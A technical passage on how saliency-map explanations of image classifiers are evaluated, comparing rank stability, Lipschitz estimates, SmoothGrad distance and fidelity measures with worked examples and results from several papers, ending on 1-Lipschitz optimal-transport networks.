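SENS(x) = max ‖g(y) − g(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The bars stand for the L2 distance. Serrurier and colleagues replaced the maximum with an average and the L2 distance with 1 − ρ so they could compare different networks.

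The L2 distance is unsuitable for this because it depends on the scale of the class scores. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by ten leaves its predicted classes unchanged but makes its gradients, and the L2 distance between any two gradient maps, ten times as large. The order of the pixels stays the same, so 1 − ρ does too. This dependence matters especially for 1-Lipschitz networks. Their gradients have a length of at most 1, so two of their gradient maps can never be more than 2 apart, whereas an ordinary network has no such limit. An L2 comparison between the two kinds of network would partly have measured the size of their gradients.

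When no two scores in a map are equal, there is a simple formula for 1 − ρ:

1 − ρ = 6 Σᵢ (rᵢ − r′ᵢ)² / (d(d² − 1))

Here rᵢ and r′ᵢ are the ranks of pixel i in the two maps. The measure is still a squared distance, but between ranks instead of scores.

### What ranks ignore

The table compares a six-pixel map, (10, 8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), with four altered versions. The first two pixels show an object and the other four are background. Kendall's τ is the share of pixel pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. The top-2 overlap is the share of the original top two pixels that stay in the top two.

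| Change to the map | L2 distance | 1 − ρ | Kendall's τ | Top-2 overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse the four background scores | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Swap the two object scores | 2.8 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Swap pixels 2 (object) and 3 | 10.7 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 50% |
| Multiply every score by 10 | 115 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Reversing the background scores would be invisible in a heatmap, but it has by far the largest effect on 1 − ρ. The third change barely affects 1 − ρ, even though it moves nearly half of the total attribution from the object to the background, which anyone would notice.

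The imbalance is worse in larger maps. If a share q of the pixels, all adjacent in the ranking, are shuffled while the others keep their ranks, the expected value of 1 − ρ is about q³. When the object covers a fifth of the image and its pixels have the highest scores, shuffling the background gives 0.8³, or 0.51, while shuffling the object's pixels among themselves gives 0.2³, or 0.008. So 1 − ρ can be about 0.5 when the scores on the object haven't changed, and close to 0 when the most important pixels have been shuffled.

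Rank stability also depends on whether attributions keep their signs. If the gradient for four pixels changes from (6, −5, 0.2, −0.1) to (−6, 5, 0.2, −0.1) between two nearby images, 1 − ρ is 1.8 with signs and 0 with absolute values. A difference in rank stability between Saliency and SmoothGrad may therefore come from how signs are handled rather than from averaging over noisy copies.

### Other ways to compare nearby maps

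Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the map by the change in the image:

L(x) = max ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ near x

This is a local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the map per unit of change in the image, so a small but sudden jump in the map gives a large value. Yeh and colleagues point out that L(x) multiplied by r is an upper bound on the max-sensitivity within radius r.

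For gradients of ReLU networks, the Lipschitz estimate can be infinite. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1. Between 0.999 and 1.001 the ratio is 1/0.002 = 500, and it grows without limit as the two points move closer. The result of a search therefore depends on how close the tested points are, while the max-sensitivity is 1 however close they are.

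SmoothGrad removes the jump. According to *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), its Lipschitz constant is at most the largest gradient of the function divided by twice the standard deviation σ of the noise. In the example, the bound is 0.5/σ, and the steepest slope of the smoothed gradient is 0.4/σ. Doubling σ halves the bound, but it also averages the gradient over a larger neighbourhood, so the map describes the image itself less closely. The bound applies to the exact average, but a real SmoothGrad map uses a limited number of noisy copies, so it also has sampling error.

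The Lipschitz estimate has the same problem with scale as the L2 distance. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) use the percentage change in the map instead, because different methods give scores of very different sizes. They propose three versions of this relative stability.

- Relative input stability divides the change in the map by the change in the image.
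- Relative representation stability divides it by the change in the network's internal activations.
- Relative output stability divides it by the change in the logits.

*From Movements to Metrics* (2024) applies all three stability metrics to a network that recognises human activities from skeleton data, but describes output stability in terms of probabilities instead of logits. This matters when the network is very confident, because the probability then barely changes, and dividing by that near-zero change makes the result very large.

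Percentage changes are also sensitive to small scores. In the six-pixel example, reversing the order of the background scores raises the last score from 0.1 to 0.4, an increase of 300%, while swapping the two object scores changes neither by more than 25%. Near-zero background pixels can therefore dominate the result when percentages are taken pixel by pixel, as they do in a rank correlation.

Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-scoring pixels that two maps share, so it ignores the order of pixels in the background. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists it with Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ as the ranking measures in common use. Top-k overlap detects the swap between object and background that ρ misses, but it ignores order within the top k and requires a choice of k. Random order in the background lowers Kendall's τ as well as ρ. When a share q of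 the pixels is in random order, τ falls to about 1 − q², which is 0.36 for a background of 80%, compared with 0.49 for ρ.

Papers that use the same correlation can treat it differently. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets negative Spearman correlations to 0 before averaging, on the grounds that they make no sense here and would lower the average. This clipping makes unrelated maps look related. For a ten-word sentence, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of ⅓, so the clipped average is about 0.13 instead of 0.

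### Random and worst-case changes

Rank stability averages over random steps, so it measures how a map responds to something like camera noise, but not whether someone could change the map on purpose. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) that two similar images with the same predicted class can have very different maps. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) reproduces examples from their paper in which imperceptible changes moved the highlights of simple gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients maps to parts of the image that no person would consider important.

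Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also searched for the worst nearby image. They treated each attribution method as a black box and used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new image to test based on the results so far. On handwritten digits, small changes to the image significantly affected the attributions from every method. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image, was the least stable, even though the search had only 40 attempts for LIME and 200 for the gradient methods. For a photograph of a dog, they found an almost indistinguishable image with a very different Saliency map, although the probability of "bull mastiff" was nearly the same for both images (0.7308 and 0.7307).

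Random steps would probably miss such cases. A 224 × 224-pixel photograph has 150,528 colour values, so a random step typically covers only about 1/388 of its length in any particular direction. If a map changes only when the image moves in one direction, a random step hardly changes it. Yeh and colleagues estimate their maximum from random samples, so the result can be far below the true maximum. Adding samples can only raise the estimate, so max-sensitivities from different numbers of samples are hard to compare, unlike averages.

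### A constant map is perfectly stable

Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant map, which carries no information about the network, has the best possible max-sensitivity. Rank correlation is undefined for a map with the same score everywhere, but a map that numbers the pixels from left to right has a rank stability of exactly 0 for every image and every network.

Conversely, an accurate map sometimes has to change. In the four-pixel linear model, with w = (−4, 3, 2, 1) and x = (0, 1, 1, 1), darkening the second pixel from 1 to 0.6 changes the contributions from (0, 3, 2, 1) to (0, 1.8, 2, 1), so the third pixel now contributes more than the second.

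| Map | 1 − ρ between the two images | μFidelity before, zero baseline | μFidelity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency | 0 | −0.2 | −0.45 |
| Gradient-times-Input | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For a linear model, Saliency is perfectly stable because the gradient is the same at every input. Gradient-times-Input is less stable because it correctly follows the features' contributions, which change with the input. Saliency's stability is also correct if the goal is to measure the slope of the output.

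Ghorbani and colleagues make a similar point about their own attacks. A Saliency map measures how sensitive the network is at one image. If the map for a slightly altered image differs, it may still correctly describe the network at the altered image, so the attack doesn't show that the method is broken.

According to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, whether a steadier map is better depends on its purpose. They describe a network that relies on both the object and background noise, with the relevant noise varying from image to image. An engineer looking for faults in this network needs to see the noise. Someone who wants to learn about the objects needs to see the parts that the network uses consistently, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think a map for this purpose may have to be more stable than the network itself.

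One could limit the stability requirement to input changes that shouldn't matter. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes a definition that calls an explanation stable if it changes little when unimportant features vary slightly. But applying this definition requires knowing which features are unimportant, which is what the saliency map is meant to show.

A more practical solution is to measure fidelity alongside stability. Yeh and colleagues pair stability with infidelity and report that moderate smoothing can improve both. Kiourti and colleagues found that methods strong on one measure were often weak on the other. SmoothGrad was the second most stable of their methods but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and Gradient-times-Input had high fidelity and low stability. They ask whether there is a trade-off between the two. The baseline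 may explain part of this pattern, at least on MNIST, where they replaced removed pixels with black. That choice favours maps of each pixel's contribution to the output over maps of the output's sensitivity to each pixel.

In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) test both whether a Grad-CAM map is stable and whether it depends on the class. They compare maps of an image before and after adding a little noise, which should be similar, and maps of the same image for two different classes, which should differ. Both comparisons use structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness patterns in small windows and equals 1 for identical images.

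On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the similarity of maps under noise rose from 0.38 with ordinary training to 0.61 with a method that trains the network to represent images of the same class similarly. But the similarity between maps for different classes also rose, from 0.20 to 0.34, so part of the added stability may come from the maps varying less in general. A method that returned the same map for every image would fail the second comparison, although one that returned a fixed map for each predicted class could pass both without otherwise using the image, as long as the noise didn't change the prediction.

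### Counting only unchanged predictions

If a small change to an image leads the network to predict a different class, the map for the predicted class should change too. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) therefore compares two maps only if the predicted class stays the same, and it reports how many pairs of images pass this filter. Bhatt and colleagues' version of sensitivity already had this condition in 2020, as Kiourti and colleagues note, and the relative stability formulas in *From Movements to Metrics* also include it.

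Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tested four attribution methods on four networks with about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They altered each image in five ways. On average, the prediction stayed the same in 34.5% of cases after Gaussian noise and 30.9% after a 15-degree rotation, but in only 1.0% after strong JPEG compression, 0.8% after brightening and 0.1% after a 20-pixel shift. They conclude that stability tests can consist almost entirely of pairs with different predictions if those pairs aren't filtered out.

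These rates probably exaggerate the problem for normal use. The networks kept their 1,000 ImageNet classes when they classified enlarged CIFAR-10 images. For COCO, they had a new 80-output final layer that was apparently untrained, so their predictions may be close to arbitrary. The published rates are also inconsistent. Another table gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet, but its average would be only 41% even if it had the highest reported rate for each of the five alterations.

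For its stability scores, the benchmark rescales Spearman's ρ to (ρ + 1)/2, so that unrelated maps score 0.5. The column labelled Spearman must contain these rescaled values, since the overall score is the plain average of the three columns. The table below converts the ImageNet results back to ρ. GradientSHAP is a randomised relative of Integrated Gradients. The top-100 overlap is the number of attribution scores in the top 100 of both maps divided by the number in the top 100 of either.

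| Method | Published Spearman score | ρ | 1 − ρ | Top-100 overlap | SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.966 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.314 | 0.885 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.603 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.060 | 0.706 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.072 | 0.342 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.570 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.037 | 0.681 |

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe a score of about 0.6 as moderate, but after conversion it means little of the original order remains. Grad-CAM's lead is large enough that it would remain after most corrections. Some of that lead comes from the coarse grid, which averages out small local changes. The low top-100 overlap shows that the peak of a Grad-CAM map still moves.

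The results for rotated and shifted images are harder to interpret. If an object moves, a correct map should move with it. The benchmark compares the two maps pixel by pixel without realigning them, so it penalises maps that move with the object and would reward one that did not move. Rotation and shifting gave a lower average overall score (0.497) than noise and brightening (0.557). Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar infer that tests based only on noise overestimate stability, but the missing alignment could also explain the gap.

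Filtering also doesn't guarantee that the network behaves the same way on both images. Its confidence could fall from 90% to 40% without a change in the predicted class, and the authors suggest limiting such shifts as a future improvement. When methods are compared on one network, the filter keeps the same images for every method. When two networks are compared, it usually keeps different images for each, and for the less robust network it keeps mainly those that are easy for that network to classify.

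### Comparing images that the network treats alike

Kiourti and colleagues also require similar outputs. They define two images as similar if the images are close to each other and their logits for the predicted class differ by at most δ. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average L2 distance between the maps of such images.

They argue that random noise is a poor way to find similar images. In one of their examples, the model misclassified about half of the copies with uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% of those with noise of up to 0.06. They therefore train a small generative network for each test image, using about 1,500 copies of that image, to produce variants that look similar and keep the predicted class. Training takes 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

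For each of three datasets, Kiourti and colleagues compared a well-trained network with one trained for only one or two passes through the data. With ordinary sensitivity, the ranking of the attribution methods depended on the network. Integrated Gradients, for example, was the least stable method on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and the fourth most stable on the poorly trained one. With the new measure, the ranking was the same for both networks on every dataset. They take this as evidence that the new measure reflects the attribution method and not the quality of the network.

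The ranking could also stay constant because the measure uses the L2 distance between unscaled maps, which gives methods with small attribution scores an advantage on every network. This advantage alone could explain the result. Computing 1 − ρ on the same generated images would be an easy way to check.

The limit on the logits is also loose. Kiourti and colleagues set δ to 5 in their examples. With two classes and one logit, a fall from 5 to 0 lowers the probability from 99% to 50%. The training loss as printed doesn't enforce the limit. It penalises a variant until its logit has fallen by δ and is zero for any larger fall, so it pushes variants towards the limit, and only the requirement that the class stay the same stops them going much further.

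Two nearby inputs can have different correct maps even when their outputs are identical. The function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) returns 0.51 at both (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), which are only 0.03 apart. The gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second, so 1 − ρ is 2, the worst possible score. Both gradients are correct because the output depends on a different variable at each point. This pair would pass the filter for unchanged predictions and any limit on the difference in outputs.

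### Randomness in the attribution method

SmoothGrad and LIME give different maps each time they run on the same image, because SmoothGrad draws new noise and LIME draws new altered copies of the image. Saliency, Gradient-times-Input, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM give the same map each time, apart from rounding errors. For SmoothGrad and LIME, rank stability between nearby images therefore reflects both this randomness and the effect of changing the image.

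Running the method twice on the same image measures the variation caused by random sampling alone. If 1 − ρ is 0.3 between these two runs and 0.35 between runs on neighbouring images, most of the apparent instability comes from sampling and would shrink with more samples. If the values are 0.02 and 0.35, the map changes mostly because the image does, and more samples would hardly reduce the instability.

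One can also use the same random draws for both images. In SmoothGrad, this means adding the same 50 noise patterns to each image, so much of the sampling error cancels between the maps. The result is closer to the stability of the exact average, but it understates how much the maps vary for someone who runs SmoothGrad with fresh noise each time.

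## The distance between a gradient map and its SmoothGrad version

A SmoothGrad map usually takes 50 or more gradient computations, while a Saliency map takes one. If the two maps of an image are the same, the extra computation was unnecessary. Serrurier and colleagues check this by measuring how far apart the maps are:

SmoothGrad distance(x) = ‖Saliency(x) − SmoothGrad(x)‖

The measure is the L2 distance between a gradient map and its SmoothGrad version, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. Each SmoothGrad map averages the gradient maps of 50 noisy copies of the input, with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. Lower distances count as better. Since both methods are fixed, the measure gives one number per network and cannot rank attribution methods.

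### What averaging does to a gradient

*Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes SmoothGrad as a random-sampling estimate of a convolution, the operation used to blur photographs. Here the convolution blurs the gradient over the space of possible images. Blurring a function's gradient gives the same result as taking the gradient of the blurred function, so as the number of noisy copies of the image grows without limit, SmoothGrad converges to the gradient of a blurred version of the network.

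*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports a seemingly contradictory conclusion by Seo and colleagues, that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. Both claims can be true, because SmoothGrad computes the gradient of a different, smoother function and leaves the network and its gradient unchanged.

When f is smooth and σ is small, the signed difference between the two maps is approximately

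E[∇f(x + ε)] − ∇f(x) ≈ (σ²/2) ∇Δf(x)

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each pixel. For a linear model the difference is zero. For f(x) = x³, the gradient is 3x² and its average over the noise is 3x² + 3σ², so the difference is 3σ² at every x, or 0.12 for σ = 0.2.

The difference is also zero for f(x) = x², although the gradient 2x changes everywhere, because the higher values on one side of x cancel the lower values on the other. A small distance therefore means that the gradient is close to its local average, which is weaker than being constant. Pixel rankings can also be unstable when the distance is zero. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂², the gradient ranks the first pixel higher at (0.51, 0.49) and the second higher at (0.49, 0.51), but the exact SmoothGrad map equals the gradient at both points.

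The approximation fails for ReLU networks, which consist of linear pieces joined at kinks. In the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it. At x = 0.9 and σ = 0.2, about 31% of the noisy copies land beyond the kink, so SmoothGrad returns 0.69 instead of 1. At x = 0.5, only 0.6% do, and the two maps are nearly equal. In ReLU networks, the distance depends on how many kinks the noisy copies cross and how much the gradient changes there.

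### Why a small distance is not evidence of fidelity

A gradient map and its SmoothGrad version can differ even when both are right, because they describe changes of different sizes. For example, the function f(x) = x + (2/k) sin(kx), with k ≈ 63, has a small ripple that repeats every 0.1. At x = 0, the gradient is 3, but SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 gives 1 because the noise covers several ripples and their slopes cancel. The distance between the two maps is therefore 2. The gradient matches the effect of a small change, since raising x by 0.001 raises the output by 0.003, while SmoothGrad matches the effect of raising x by 0.5, which raises the output by 0.5.

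Conversely, the maps can agree and both score badly on fidelity. In the four-pixel linear model with w = (−4, 3, 2, 1), averaging doesn't change the gradient, yet the Saliency map had a μFidelity of −0.2 with a zero baseline. Serrurier and colleagues found small distances for their 1-Lipschitz networks and concluded that these networks don't need averaging over noisy copies. The measure can support this kind of conclusion, provided the distances are comparable.

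### Error from using a limited number of copies

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* gives separate definitions for the average over a sample of points and the expected value that it estimates. If the signed gradient is compared with an average over n copies, the expected squared distance is

‖E[∇f(x + ε)] − ∇f(x)‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ Var[∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ]

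The first term is the squared difference between the exact maps. The second is sampling error, which is inversely proportional to the number of copies. The table shows both for f(x) = x³ at x = 1 and σ = 0.2.

| Copies | Squared exact difference | Sampling error | Root of the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.147 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.13 |
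| Unlimited | 0.014 | 0 | 0.12 |

With 50 noisy copies, two thirds of the squared distance is sampling error. This error is determined by the variance of each pixel's gradient, which is also the pixel's VarGrad score. For f(x) = x², the exact difference is zero, but 50 copies typically give a distance of 0.06. With a finite sample, the distance therefore responds to a gradient that changes at a constant rate, but the size of the response depends on the number of copies, n.

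Zhou and colleagues observed that a SmoothGrad map converged at around 50 to 70 copies, and Smilkov and colleagues found 50 sufficient. But both groups judged this by eye. An L2 distance adds up errors over all the values in a photograph, including errors that are invisible in a heatmap.

One can remove the sampling error on average by computing two independent SmoothGrad maps, A and B, subtracting the signed gradient from each, multiplying the two differences pixel by pixel and adding up the products. The errors in A and B are independent, so they cancel in expectation and leave the squared distance between the gradient and the exact SmoothGrad map. The sum for a single image can be negative, so it is best to average over many images before taking the square root.

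### Comparing distances between networks

Like the L2 version of the stability test, the SmoothGrad distance depends on the scale of the class scores, which gives 1-Lipschitz networks a built-in advantage. Serrurier and colleagues list 1 − ρ as another way to compare two maps, but they report the SmoothGrad distance in L2.

Dividing the distance by the length of the gradient corrects for scale but produces very large values where the gradient is nearly zero. For f(x) = x³, the difference of 0.12 is 4% of the gradient at x = 1 and 400% at x = 0.1.

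The 1-Lipschitz limit does not by itself keep the gradient steady. The function f(x) = |x| is 1-Lipschitz, but at x = 0.01 its gradient is 1 and its SmoothGrad value is about 0.04. Serrurier and colleagues prove that an ideally trained network has the same gradient all along the line from an image to its counterpart in the other class. Random noise moves a photograph almost entirely off that line, so the proof does not cover most of the noisy copies.

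The paper doesn't specify whether the maps were normalised before the comparison, which matters because averaging often shrinks a map. If the gradient is (4, 3, 2, 1) and SmoothGrad gives exactly half of each value, the L2 distance is 2.7 without normalisation and zero if both maps are scaled to the same maximum. It also doesn't specify whether the squared differences were summed or averaged over pixels. If they were summed, the same typical difference per value would give a colour photograph a distance 14 times that of a FashionMNIST picture, so distances on different datasets would not be comparable.

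The treatment of signs is also unclear, because saliency is defined as an absolute value and SmoothGrad as a signed average. Under these definitions, the distance for the linear model with w = (−4, 3, 2, 1) is 8, because the first pixel scores 4 in one map and −4 in the other. A linear 1-Lipschitz network would have a distance of about 1.4 if its gradient had length 1 and negative entries made up half of the squared length. The published distances for the trained 1-Lipschitz networks are all below 0.01. Unless their gradients were very short or almost nowhere negative, the computation probably included a step that the formulas omit, such as taking absolute values of both maps or averaging over pixels.

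If the computation used absolute values, the distance also depends on whether they were taken before or after averaging. *BayesGrad* (2018), which explains predictions about graphs such as molecules, takes them before. For f(x) = x² at x = 0 and σ = 0.2, taking them before averaging gives 0.32, and taking them after gives 0. Because the plain gradient is 0, these values are also the distances.

### How much noise 0.2 is

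A standard deviation of 0.2 is 20% of the range on FashionMNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. This is the top of the 10 to 20% range that Smilkov and colleagues found to work well, although they noticed that the best level depends on the image. Pixel values in the ImageNet photographs and the cat and dog photographs may span about 255 units, as in the stability test. If so, and if 0.2 is in the same units, the noise is only about 0.08% of the range.

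SmoothGrad then averages gradients over nearly identical copies of the image, so the distance would be small for almost any network. This may be why the published distances on photographs are close to zero for both kinds of network. By the σ² rule, noise at 20% of the range would give a difference about 65,000 times as large, though the rule would be inaccurate over such a wide neighbourhood. The paper has no information on how the CelebA images were scaled, so the relative noise on that dataset is unknown.

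Larger noise also pushes pixels outside the range of valid values. Zhou and colleagues generated 50 copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet images with noise at 20% of that range. On average, 12.6% of the pixels were out of range, and every image was affected. Half of all noise draws push a black pixel below the minimum value. Part of the distance between a gradient map and its SmoothGrad version can therefore come from the network's response to invalid pixel values.

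Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, proportional to its distance from the nearer end of the range:

σᵢ = min(xᵢ − x_min, x_max − xᵢ) / 2.24

The constant 2.24 corresponds to the setting Zhou and colleagues recommend, which keeps at least 95% of the draws within the range. A completely black or white pixel gets no noise. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, the expected share of invalid values falls from 16% to 1.4%. Zhou and colleagues call this share the inherent noise of the map. AdaptGrad is designed to reduce it, so the reduction doesn't by itself show that the maps are more accurate. AdaptGrad also uses less noise on most pixels, which tends to bring the map closer to the plain gradient. A lower SmoothGrad distance with AdaptGrad would therefore be weak evidence about the network.

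### Stability and fidelity according to Ye and Farnia

Researchers also use saliency maps to learn things about the world, such as which part of a retinal photograph relates to anaemia. For this purpose, the map should not depend on which patients happened to be in the training data. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) studies whether SmoothGrad reduces this dependence.

They imagine training a network twice, on two datasets that differ in one example, and define the stability error from the effect this can have on a map. They prove an upper bound on the error for the plain gradient, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The bound for SmoothGrad is the same expression multiplied by

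(constant/σ)^(1/(βc + 1))

where β limits how quickly the slope of the training loss changes and c sets the size of the training steps. More noise therefore gives a lower bound. Ye and Farnia describe the improvement as a factor of 1/σ in their introduction, but the exponent in the theorem is smaller than 1. With βc = 1, doubling σ lowers the bound by 29%, not by half. For very small σ, the SmoothGrad bound is even higher than the one for the plain gradient, although the two maps may be almost the same. It is thus informative only when there is enough noise.

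The proof relies on Stein's lemma, which expresses the average gradient through the function's outputs alone:

E[∇f(x + ε)] = E[ε · f(x + ε)] / σ²

Two networks with nearly the same outputs around an image therefore have similar SmoothGrad maps, even if their gradients differ. For example, the rippled function above never differs from f(x) = x by more than 0.032. At x = 0 its gradient is 3 and that of f(x) = x is 1, but SmoothGrad gives 1 for both. Retraining a network may change such ripples while hardly affecting its outputs.

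Ye and Farnia then show that smoothing reduces what they call fidelity, which they define in a footnote as faithfulness to the original saliency map. Their fidelity error is the SmoothGrad distance between signed maps, with the exact average instead of a sample. The plain gradient has perfect fidelity by this definition, whatever the network does, so this result doesn't imply that smoothing makes μFidelity worse. Kiourti and colleagues' finding that SmoothGrad was stable but poor in fidelity is separate evidence, because they measured fidelity by removing pixels.

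The fidelity error is at most Λσ√m, where m is the number of input values and Λ depends on the network's weights. The proof requires an activation function whose slope changes gradually, which excludes ReLU. In the one-variable ReLU example, the difference is almost ½ at some points next to the kink, however small σ is, so no bound proportional to σ can hold. For smooth functions the bound can be very loose, because it grows in proportion to σ, while the actual difference for small σ grows with σ².

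Ye and Farnia trained ResNet34 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 networks on ImageNet. Retraining after every change to a single example would have taken too long, so they trained two networks on separate parts of the data and measured the L2 distance between the two networks' maps. As σ rose, this distance fell consistently, while the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps rose.

The L2 distance could fall partly because opposing gradients cancel in the average, which gives the maps smaller values. Ye and Farnia also used two measures that depend less on scale, structural similarity (SSIM) and the overlap of the top 500 pixels, which is the number of pixels in both top sets divided by the number in either. The table gives some of their ImageNet results, with 100 noisy copies and noise at 15% of the range. Swin-T is a vision transformer and ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network.

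| What differs between the networks | Map | SSIM, plain | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training images | Gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training images | Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Training recipe | Gradient | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Gradient | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
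| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

Smoothing increased the overlap in every row, so smaller maps cannot explain the whole improvement. But the smoothed maps still differ greatly between networks. An overlap of 0.122 means they share roughly 109 of their top 500 pixels, compared with 57 before smoothing. SSIM fell in two of the five rows.

Ye and Farnia recommend choosing σ according to the purpose of the map. Someone investigating a misclassification should smooth little, because they need to know what this particular network does, including its quirks. Someone looking for patterns in the data can smooth more, because the map doesn't have to describe the individual network as closely.

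In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) analyse smoothing in terms of frequencies, where high frequencies correspond to ripples like the one above. They argue that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels, so the noise in a gradient map can reflect the network's actual behaviour. In their account, methods such as Grad-CAM get smoother maps by explaining a surrogate, a simplified stand-in for the network. They call the resulting loss of faithfulness an "explanation gap" and measure it. They also reduce the noise at its source by regularising the network's own reliance on high frequencies.

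### Other distances between maps

Researchers can use the same L2 distance or rank correlation for several purposes, and the result they want depends on what differs between the two maps.

| What differs | Example | Desired distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small change to the image | Rank stability | Small |
| Averaging over noisy copies | SmoothGrad distance | Small, if the aim is to avoid averaging |
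| The training data | Ye and Farnia's stability test | Small |
| Learned or random weights | Randomisation test | Large |
| The attribution method | Disagreement studies | Small only if the methods answer the same question |

In the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, a saliency map should change when the model's weights are scrambled. Ye and Farnia point out that this test is independent of their own, which leaves the relation between images and labels unchanged. SmoothGrad passes the randomisation test, but Ye and Farnia leave the effect of the noise level σ on the result to future work.

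In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) criticise the randomisation test. Noisy, uninformative maps can score very well on it, because two unrelated noise patterns always differ. Suppose that half of the variance in a map is noise and the rest is a pattern that stays the same after randomisation. The correlation between the maps before and after randomisation is then 0.5. If averaging reduces the noise variance to a fiftieth, the correlation rises to 0.98, so the smoother method looks much less sensitive to the weights although its pattern is the same. Binder and colleagues also show that randomising a network from the output downwards tends to preserve the influence of strongly active channels in the layers below, so some similarity between the maps is correct.

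Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two fixes in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One averages each method's maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes when all the model's weights are randomized, instead of comparing maps directly.

Disagreement studies compare different methods on the same network and input. Krishna and colleagues, who reported the low correlations between methods mentioned earlier, also check whether two methods select the same top features, rank them in the same order and give them the same signs. These checks separate kinds of disagreement that a single L2 distance would combine.

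Serrurier and colleagues describe the distance from Saliency to "other attribution methods such as Smoothgrad" as imperceptible for their 1-Lipschitz networks, but they report distances only to SmoothGrad. A small distance to SmoothGrad doesn't imply a small distance to the other methods. In the four-pixel linear model, the signed gradient is (−4, 3, 2, 1) and equals its SmoothGrad map exactly, but the Gradient-times-Input map is (0, 3, 2, 1), which is 4 away. Smoothing can't reduce this distance, because the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, while Gradient-times-Input measures how much each pixel contributes to the output.

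## The five methods compared on ordinary and 1-Lipschitz networks

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues apply fidelity, rank stability and the SmoothGrad distance to the same attribution maps. The first version of their study, *When adversarial attacks become interpretable counterfactual explanations* (2022), compares networks on FashionMNIST and CelebA. A later version, presented at NeurIPS in 2023, also covers ImageNet. Serrurier and colleagues argue that Saliency, which needs the least computation of the five methods, becomes a reliable explanation if the network is 1-Lipschitz and trained with a particular loss.

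### What an OTNN is

An OTNN (optimal transport neural network) is 1-Lipschitz, so its score f satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖ for any two images x and y. If the sign of the score decides the class and an image scores 3, no change with norm below 3 can alter the predicted class. This guarantees protection against adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a network misclassify them.

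To enforce the limit, Serrurier and colleagues keep each layer's weights close to an orthogonal matrix, which doesn't stretch its input. They also replace ReLU with GroupSort2, an activation that sorts the values in pairs and, unlike ReLU, discards none of them.

The training loss is older than the study. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, proposed it for two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1:

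Loss(f) = E₋[f(x)] − E₊[f(x)] + λ E[max(0, m − y·f(x))]

Here E₊ and E₋ are averages over the images of each class. The first two terms push the average scores of the classes apart. Since the scores of two images cannot differ by more than the distance between them, the largest possible gap equals the average distance between images of the two classes when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. Finding this pairing is an optimal transport problem. The last term, with weight λ, penalises images that are on the wrong side of the decision boundary or have a score within m of it.

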